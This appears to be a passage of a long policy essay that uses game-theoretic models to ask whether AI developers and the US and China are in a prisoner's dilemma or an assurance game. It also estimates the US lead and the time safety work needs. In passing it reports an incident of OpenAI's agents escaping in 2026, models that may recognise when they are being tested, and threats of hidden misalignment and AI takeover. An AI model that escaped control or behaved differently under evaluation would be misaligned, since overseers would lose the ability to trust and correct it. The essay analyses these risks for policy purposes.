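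As with the germ, the kind of agreement developers need depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they need enforcement, with a penalty for cheating larger than the 0.30 each would gain from it. In the assurance game, they need trust and information that justifies it, and each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 58% likely to do so. Where restraint is better whatever the other developer does, correct beliefs about the risks are enough.

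(Other numbers give other games. If *a* is 0.5, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, each developer wants to race alone but would sooner let its rival win than race against it. Game theorists call this chicken.)

### Where the dilemma ends

Several researchers have tried to find the point at which a prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) compare what a country gains on average by racing against a cautious rival with the harm to both countries from the dangers that racing brings. They calculate the gain by multiplying the increase in the country's chance of coming first by the difference in value between coming first and second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and in an assurance game if the harm is larger. The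 model has no case in which restraint is best whatever the rival does, because they assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. They acknowledge that a different assumption would change the game.

They also look at countries that choose in every round whether to race, until one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). The threat of punishing a country that cheats works only while more rounds are likely. As AGI gets close, more rounds become unlikely, so the countries face the same incentives as in the one-round game, just when restraint matters most.

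*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simpler threshold. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma ends once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). That is 50% if the two are equally large, 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so many people who run the race may not be in a prisoner's dilemma by their own estimates. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, because the post compares racing with nobody building superintelligence. If developers only slow down, one of them still comes first, and the fear of losing matters again, as in the illustration.

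Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead of the other. They assume that a state that races and wins causes a disaster 15% of the time. In one case, the two states are level, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. Their formulas then imply that both race if a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, in which each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

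If one state's lead is twice the advantage that racing would give its rival, however, the leader does best to pause even if the rival races. The rival keeps racing unless a disaster is at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good, since it has little chance of winning if both are careful. Only the weaker side then needs persuading. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that accumulating dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

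### The argument that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that racing is a mistake. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

If an AI system could defeat every army, a state that sees its rival about to build one has good reason to attack the project first, because afterwards it could not defend itself. A project of that size would be hard to hide. And if spies can steal the technology, racing produces no lead. Losing control of such a powerful system would also be more dangerous. The system would probably have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the state kept control,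 the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its enemies. In the United States, they could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related criticism of Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that the United States could get superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

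Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

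That comfortable margin depends on the 10 and the 2, which are only illustrative. A decisive military advantage makes both racing and losing more dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the danger of losing is greater. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. If it cares only about its own survival, it will build. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%, the United States would refrain. So their argument gives states a strong reason to seek an agreement, but a weaker reason to hold back without one.

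In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country gets 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because a race increases several risks, including takeover by misaligned AI, preventive war and social collapse, and leaves less time for safety research. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not let a country dominate the others. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead in AI may not bring military supremacy.

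They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strictest sense. A country now gets 3 against a cautious rival whether it races or not, and against a rival that races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Racing never leaves it worse off, so it should race if it has any doubt that its rival will be cautious. This would change only if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3, which is plausible if a lone racer could still lose control of its AI.

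Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that a country's choice influences its rival's. A country that races may convince its rival to race too, or that mutual restraint is impossible. Under their final payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to.

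### Is the rival racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the AI race, argued in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing towards AGI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he also thinks that talk of a race makes cooperation harder by creating mistrust. An article in The Wire China also said that China did not appear to be racing, although commissions and think tanks in Washington were calling for an AGI Manhattan Project to beat China.

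This evidence is about China's national strategy and does not cover all Chinese companies. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chinese policy may also have changed since then. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about 2025, some Americans were urging their government to respond to a race that did not yet exist, and the response might have started one.

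An article in Lawfare objects to calling competition in AI a "race", because it has no finish line. Others quickly copy what the leader learns, so coming first brings a temporary advantage. In the illustration, this raises *a*, since losing is less bad when the loser can catch up. A higher *a* makes restraint more attractive.

### Why developers might race anyway

The models above assume that both sides see the same risks, but the two may disagree about them. Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and one developer thinks the risks are 50% and 60%, while its rival thinks they are 10% and 20%. The confident rival believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. The worried developer would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that the rival will race, so it races too. For an assurance game to end in restraint, both developers must be worried, and each must know that the other is.

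*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, defends the prisoner's dilemma view partly on these grounds. The enormous prize for winning need not be real, as long as decision-makers believe in it. The post concedes that the dilemma would become an assurance game if developers expected racing to cost them control of their AI, but argues that only evidence and persuasion can bring this about. A failure of alignment may stay hidden inside a company, unlike overfishing, which visibly depletes fish stocks. Some failures are now public, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so this obstacle is smaller than when the post appeared.

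Developers may also trust their own methods more than their rivals'. In Grace's ice analogy, someone expects to sprint more carefully than Bob, who might run anyway. The danger of misalignment then becomes a reason to race. Take the case in which restraint is always better, and suppose each developer believes that its own AI would cause a disaster 5% of the time and its rival's would do so 30% of the time. Racing alone now seems worth 0.95, compared with 0.90 for mutual restraint. If the rival races and each is equally likely to win, joining in seems worth about 0.76, compared with 0.56 for holding back. Both race, and each believes it is making the world safer, though at most one of them can be right.

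A careful developer may be able to make its rival safer without beating it. In one of Grace's models from 2022, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed but gets half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work. The careful developer does best to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety. Grace has little confidence in the model's details, and the result depends on the rival using the careful developer's safety work.

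People who understand the risk may still accept it because they can't bear to lose. If a developer considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster, *a* is 0, and the developer should join a race at any risk short of certain disaster. It should race even against a cautious rival if *q* is below 50%. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who held the opposite view, that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. This disagreement is about which outcome is worse, so no calculation can settle it.

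Some executives may also have a personal motive to race. A reader commenting on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who thinks this way stands to lose a lot from a long pause, even if every rival joins it.

### Do developers want to slow down at all?

The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game only if they prefer mutual restraint to a race. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says a pause for alignment research looks like "economic suicide" to a company. That may explain why none of them pauses alone, but it doesn't show that they would like to pause together. The people who run these companies would share in the benefits of AI and in any disaster, so the speed they choose for themselves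 may be close to the speed they would choose for everyone. If they prefer racing together to waiting together, they are in what game theorists call deadlock, and they would gain nothing from an agreement to wait.

The usual reply is that competition can lead a company to take risks it would avoid if its rivals avoided them too, as happens in the formal race models. An executive could also reject an indefinite ban but welcome a year or two for safety testing if the other companies took the same time.

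One test of this is whether developers lobby for measures that would slow everyone down, including themselves. Much of the industry's lobbying has had the opposite aim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the biggest technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who argued against letting each American state make its own AI rules because it would slow the country down in the race.

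The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, which gives the test some evidence on the other side. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. A company that would welcome a joint slowdown may not lobby for one if it thinks lobbying would fail, and a company in the lead may lobby for one to keep its rivals behind it. It would be much better evidence if a developer lobbied for a specific, binding limit that would set it back more than its rivals.

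## How much time safety needs and how long a lead lasts

AI safety requires coordination with China if the extra time that safety work needs before AI reaches dangerous capabilities is longer than the American lead. If it is shorter, the United States can use its lead to do the work without China's cooperation. If it is longer, either rivals slow down too or someone builds dangerous AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

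### What a lead can buy

Suppose that two developers advance at the same speed and the leader is L months ahead, so its rival would need L months to get to where the leader is now. The leader then slows to a fraction v of its rival's speed. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the leader makes v, so the gap closes by 1 − v, and the rival catches up after

L / (1 − v)

months. By then the leader has made vL / (1 − v) months of progress, which would have taken it vL / (1 − v) months at full speed. The time it has gained is the difference:

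L / (1 − v) − vL / (1 − v) = L

So a lead of L months gives the leader L months of extra time, whatever speed it chooses. If a leader with a nine-month lead slows to half speed (v = 0.5), the rival catches up after 18 months. The leader makes nine months of progress in that time, so it has gained nine extra months. If it stopped completely, the rival would catch up after nine months, and the leader would again have gained nine. Slowing down gently spreads the extra time over a longer period but doesn't add to it. A leader that wants to stay three months ahead can use only six of its nine months.

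The leading developer can choose when to use the time its lead provides. In his September essay, Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a month of delay is more useful the closer AI is to being dangerous. But nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, so a developer that saves its lead for the best moment may miss that moment.

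The calculation assumes that the rival keeps a constant speed and neither steals nor copies anything. If those assumptions fail, the result can change a lot in either direction. These are the figures for a nine-month lead when the leader halves its speed:

| | Rival catches up after | Leader has gained |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival keeps its speed and copies nothing** | 18 months | 9 months |
| **Rival doubles its speed** | 6 months | 3 months |
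| **Rival steals everything the leader has after six months** | 6 months | 3 months |
| **Half of the rival's speed comes from copying the leader** | 36 months | 18 months |

A single theft wipes out whatever remains of the lead. Steady copying makes the lead last longer when the leader slows down, because the rival then has less to copy and slows down too. If a share f of the rival's speed comes from the leader's progress, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − f) months.

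### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then compares when American and Chinese models reached the same score. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Up to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

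More recent figures are similar. In a LessWrong discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a reader pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on the index. The first American model to beat that score had come out exactly six months earlier. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. These estimates may not be independent, since commentators probably look at the same test results.

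Other reports describe the two countries as nearly level, but a small gap in scores can take a long time to close. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% and called it the lowest on record. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index. That is about 5% of a top score and corresponds to four months. The Stanford figure is on a different scale, so it can't be converted to months in the same way, but it is compatible with a lead of several months.

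All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models, the real lead is longer than the measured one.

Individual American companies have much shorter leads over one another. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, listed index scores in April 2026 of 158 for OpenAI's best model, 157 for Google's and 156 for Anthropic's. If 8 points take four months, OpenAI's 2-point lead over Anthropic is about one month. The evidence is weak, because the site had confirmation of only Anthropic's score. It also gave an Alibaba model 155, which would put China six weeks behind. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures.

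If the American scores are roughly right, though, a company that slowed down alone could gain about a month. American companies could use the country's lead of six to nine months only if they slowed down together, by agreement or because a law required it. Abu Baker makes this point about a slowdown of around a month, saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to coordinate with each other but not with China.

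### Copying, theft and computing power

The gap between American and Chinese models could change if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026) distinguishes Chinese capabilities that come from China's own chips, data and researchers from those that come from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Its authors, tilmanr and Schaeffer, think distillation may contribute a lot. *America First*, a newsletter post, suggests that slowing American developers would therefore probably slow open models in other countries too, but says this is speculation.

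If a third of Chinese progress depends on American progress, a nine-month lead lasts 13.5 months, and if half does, it lasts 18. But a country that can distil American models may also be able to steal them. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is an illusion if China can take most of it overnight, and that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because slowing down would give the companies time to improve their security. That works only if they finish those improvements before China steals the models.

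Parrack's main argument is that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China (Wang says seven), and that this matters more than a lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American company could then slow to little more than half of full speed without losing any of its lead.

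The record so far doesn't show such an advantage. If American developers had been advancing 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones since 2023, the gap on Epoch AI's index should have grown by more than five months a year. Instead, the gap averaged about seven months up to 2025 and was about six months in October 2026. Parrack could reply that computing power turns into research speed only once AI systems do much of the research, which is a recent development. Copying may also have cancelled out the American advantage. If either explanation is right, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead suggests. Another possibility is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. They would go on doing so if the Americans slowed down, so this explanation wouldn't give the United States extra time.

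### One or two years, or many

In his second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He meant choices such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day that "in order to get risk very small, many years of slowdown are required". He added that the American lead over China "is nowhere near that long", so "international coordination is likely required". He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps them.

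In his first essay, in September, Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He doesn't say in his second essay how much time the right choices would take.

Most estimates put the American lead at six to nine months, so by the simple calculation, the United States acting alone could not gain even Amodei's extra year or two. It could gain some of that time if China depends heavily on copying. If half of Chinese progress comes from copying, a lead of six to nine months would give 12 to 18 months. That is still far short of Lifland's many years. Getting five years from a nine-month lead would require 85% of Chinese progress to depend on American progress.

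Amodei and Lifland also seem to have different standards of safety. Greatly reducing a risk is easier than reaching high confidence that superintelligent AI is aligned, and neither of them says what number "very small" means. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and would accept 5% needs less time than someone who insists on 0.1%, even if they agree about every technical question. Amodei and Lifland weigh the danger of delay differently too. One of Amodei's reasons against a pause is to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and negotiate. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China.

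The delays Amodei has proposed would fit within the American lead. According to the AI Futures Project's model, his waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions. The United States could therefore probably adopt this measure without China. Lifland supports it but thinks it would provide far too little time.

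*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Amodei's position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", the view that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else could justify Anthropic's "race to the top", and complains that he asserts it without argument. That complaint is fair, but Amodei's belief could be true even if it suits Anthropic. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but doubts they will be enough for what comes next. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that operational excellence seems achievable for Anthropic, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

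### What outside evaluators found

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. It supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone shows only that such a misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, moderate arguments can make a strong case, unless they all fail for the same reason. A model that can tell when researchers are testing it might undermine more than one of these arguments, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

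Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

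METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring about a different danger, that a model might automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the company had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on other evidence, which showed that the model was not capable of such research in key fields.

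By November METR was less sure about capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In the spring and October reviews, METR was reassured mostly by what the models could not do. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and developers will need positive evidence of alignment to replace it. The reviews don't show how many months of work it will take to produce that evidence.

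Nobody has a good way to find out how much time safety needs. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described the company's fixed tests, its monitoring of models in training and use, and its attempts to provoke bad behaviour, along with the shortcomings of each. "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it," the company wrote. It is equally hard to say how much more progress is needed, so Amodei's estimate of a year or two and Lifland's of many years are both informed guesses.

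Reasonable guesses about how hard AI safety is vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones. He used a graph by his colleague Chris Olah on which the difficulty of AI safety runs from trivial, through developing the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to impossible. If safety is about as hard as the steam engine, developers can solve it by building AI and fixing what goes wrong, but if it is about as hard as Apollo, they need a large, deliberate effort, and a nine-month lead may be much too short for that.

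### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement changes both how much time safety needs and how long a lead lasts. The best public evidence on its pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its figures. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

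The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

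If American developers have accelerated and Chinese ones haven't, the usual estimates understate the lead. Epoch AI measures how long ago an American model had the score that a Chinese model has now. The calculation at the start of this section depends instead on how long China will take to reach today's American level. Suppose the American frontier moved at twice its old pace between April and October 2026, and a Chinese model matched the April level in October. Epoch AI's method would put the lead at six months, but a Chinese developer still moving at the old pace would need 12 months to reach the October American level.

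But faster progress also leaves less time for safety work. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and, at the old pace, 24 months away from a dangerous level of capability, and that safety work will take 24 months from now. Then the outcome depends on who speeds up:

| What doubles its speed | Extra time safety needs | Extra time the lead provides |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 months | 9 months |
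| **Both developers** | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| **Only the leader** | 12 months | 21 months |
| **Both developers and safety research** | 0 months | 4.5 months |

When both developers double their speed, the leader reaches the dangerous level after 12 months, with safety work only half done, and its rival reaches it 4.5 months later. The leader can't finish the safety work before its rival reaches that level unless the rival waits too. When only the leader speeds up, its rival takes 33 months to reach the dangerous level, which leaves plenty of time for the safety work. China's shortage of computing power makes this case more likely, but the rival could also speed up by stealing a model that is good at AI research.

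In the last row, nobody needs to slow down, because AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else. Developers hope for something like this, though Lifland calls their plans for it "nebulous". Some safety work, such as monitoring models and securing computers, is ordinary engineering that AI can probably speed up a lot. But METR's estimate covers tasks where it is clear what counts as success, and researchers trying to find out whether a model is aligned often lack a reliable test of success. So AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than the hardest part of safety research, which makes a short lead less likely to be enough.

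### Could ordinary caution be enough?

Some people expect safety to require much less than this. In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, called the extra burden of making AI safe the alignment tax. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to build an unaligned system, and if it is infinite, people must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Between these extremes, researchers can lower the tax, or people can become more willing to accept it, for instance by agreeing that everyone will. Lowering the tax can therefore partly substitute for coordination. Training on human feedback has a negative tax in some respects, since it also makes models more useful to customers.

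Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. Even at 2%, a rival nine months behind would need 450 months, or more than 37 years, to catch up. If safety requires only these measures, it doesn't require an agreement with China.

But the estimate leaves out a long pause, because most people who want one want China to pause too. It treats safety work as a small permanent reduction in speed, like the one extra testing would cause. Lifland is talking about a delay of years while researchers find out how to align a superintelligence. A country with a nine-month lead can easily stay ahead despite the small slowdown, but not despite a delay that long.

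Caution may also save time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so it might have progressed just as fast by working more steadily. This is a good argument for preventing accidents that developers notice, but it doesn't apply to hidden misalignment, which causes no delay until it is too late.

In *Success without Dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. Fairly simple measures, such as rewarding good behaviour accurately, testing systems for weaknesses and having AI systems check one another, might align systems of roughly human ability. Those systems could then help to align their successors and defend against dangerous AI. He did not mean this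 as a reason to relax. His argument is a reason to doubt that coordination is indispensable, but coordination could still be well worth having, because a real chance of success by luck is compatible with a large risk of disaster.

His story holds only if developers have enough time between the arrival of human-level AI and that of much more capable systems to try the simple measures, notice what fails and put human-level systems to work on the problem. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic shortens that period. The incidents of 2026 also count against the idea that ordinary caution will be enough, though not decisively. Amodei reports that incidents less severe than OpenAI's happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests that even companies that take safety seriously did not prevent them. But ordinary caution is supposed to work by learning from small accidents.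 The damage was small, and both OpenAI and Anthropic responded by slowing some of their training, according to Cotra.

Cotra also cites statements by researchers and industry leaders, including Christiano, who now consider the risk of losing control urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. This view is compatible with expecting a low alignment tax, because a method that adds little overhead may still take years to invent.

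## Whether one careless developer is enough

Even if some developers learn to make powerful AI safe in time, others may not use their methods. If one careless developer can harm everyone, an agreement has to cover every developer that could build a dangerous system. The agreement can leave some developers out if careful developers can protect the rest of the world from a careless one, and in that case the world may not need an agreement at all.

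### What kind of public good safety is

A public good is something that people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others, such as clean air. Some public goods take much more cooperation than others. AI Impacts (2016) applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett to AI safety. Barrett distinguishes five kinds:

| Kind of good | What decides how much the world gets | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
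|---|---|---|---|
| **Best shot** | The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
| **Weakest link** | The least effort anyone makes | Eradicating a disease | Usually |
| **Sum of efforts** | Everyone's efforts together | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| **Mutual restraint** | What countries refrain from doing | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| **Common standard** | Countries doing the same thing | Measuring time | No |

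AI Impacts considered the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence a best-shot good, because a country has reason to solve it even if no other country helps. Persuading countries not to seize the benefits of superintelligence for themselves was a matter of mutual restraint, and so much harder. (The analysis assumed that governments would lead AI development, which they don't at present.)

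Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues divide the problem further in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). They class breakthroughs, such as ways to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, as best-shot goods. Common standards for assessing safety depend on combined efforts, partly because developers might otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. Basic safety and monitoring are weakest-link goods, which every country that develops or uses AI has to provide.

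One laboratory can discover a safety method for everyone, but each developer must then do the extra work of using it. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) worried that even if safety took only about 10% more effort, many developers might skip it. Some may never get the chance to use the method. Blomquist and colleagues note that safety research often makes AI more capable too, so a country may not want to share it with a rival.

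A common argument for putting international cooperation first compares AI to smallpox. While any country still had the disease, all the others had to keep vaccinating. Similarly, a single misaligned superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, because it could stop every project capable of opposing it. The least careful country or company would determine what happened to everyone, and its recklessness could make years of safety research elsewhere useless.

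But if the first superintelligence can stop all the others, only the winner's care matters, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A careless developer is then dangerous only if it finishes first, though its haste makes that more likely. A careful winner could protect everyone. The comparison with smallpox works better if several developers reach the dangerous level at about the same time and none can stop the others.

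### The risk from several developers

Suppose that five developers each build a system that has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

Now suppose that four of them are more careful, with a risk of 1% each, and the fifth is careless, with a risk of 20%:

1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.80) = 23%

In the group of equals, each developer contributes equally to the total risk, which is almost the sum of the five individual risks. If one developer became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 7.8%. In the unequal group, the careless developer accounts for nearly all the risk. If the other four became perfectly safe, the total would still be 20%, but if the careless one became as safe as they are now, it would fall to 4.9%. An agreement among only the four careful developers would therefore reduce the total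 risk very little.

These figures assume that every failure becomes a catastrophe. If other developers or governments have a chance c of containing a failure, each developer's risk is multiplied by 1 − c:

| Chance of containing a failure | Five developers at 2% | Four at 1%, one at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 9.6% | 23% |
| **50%** | 4.9% | 12% |
| **90%** | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| **99%** | 0.1% | 0.2% |

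If each failure has a 90% chance of being contained, the group with a careless developer is safer than a group of five careful developers who each have a 1% chance of a failure that nobody can contain. So step 3 of the argument depends on how good the defence is.

Containment also gives careful developers a reason to keep building AI. Suppose only the four careful developers could contain a failure. If they all quit, the careless one remains, with a 20% risk. If they stay, they add their own risks, but a 14% chance of containment is enough to offset them. If their presence makes the careless developer hurry, raising its risk from 20% to 30%, they need about a 40% chance of containment.

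In practice, the risks are probably not independent, since developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. This makes it less likely that at least one developer will fail, but also less likely that the others could contain a failure. If five developers each have a 2% risk of failure and would all fail in the same circumstances, the chance of any failure is 2% instead of 9.6%. But if a failure happened, no developer would have a trustworthy AI system to contain it.

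The number of developers also matters. If a thousand groups could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Even if defenders could contain 90% of failures, the risk of catastrophe would still be 9.5%.

### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, which would have let very many people cause a disaster. Most people would never have built one, but the few who did would have destroyed many cities.

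His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has these features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
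- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly those that involve vital national security interests.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

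He describes four types of vulnerability, and AI could produce any of them:

- **Type 1:** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want to cause mass destruction can do so. The bomb made of glass and metal is an example.
- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do things that might.
- **Type 2b:** Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation.
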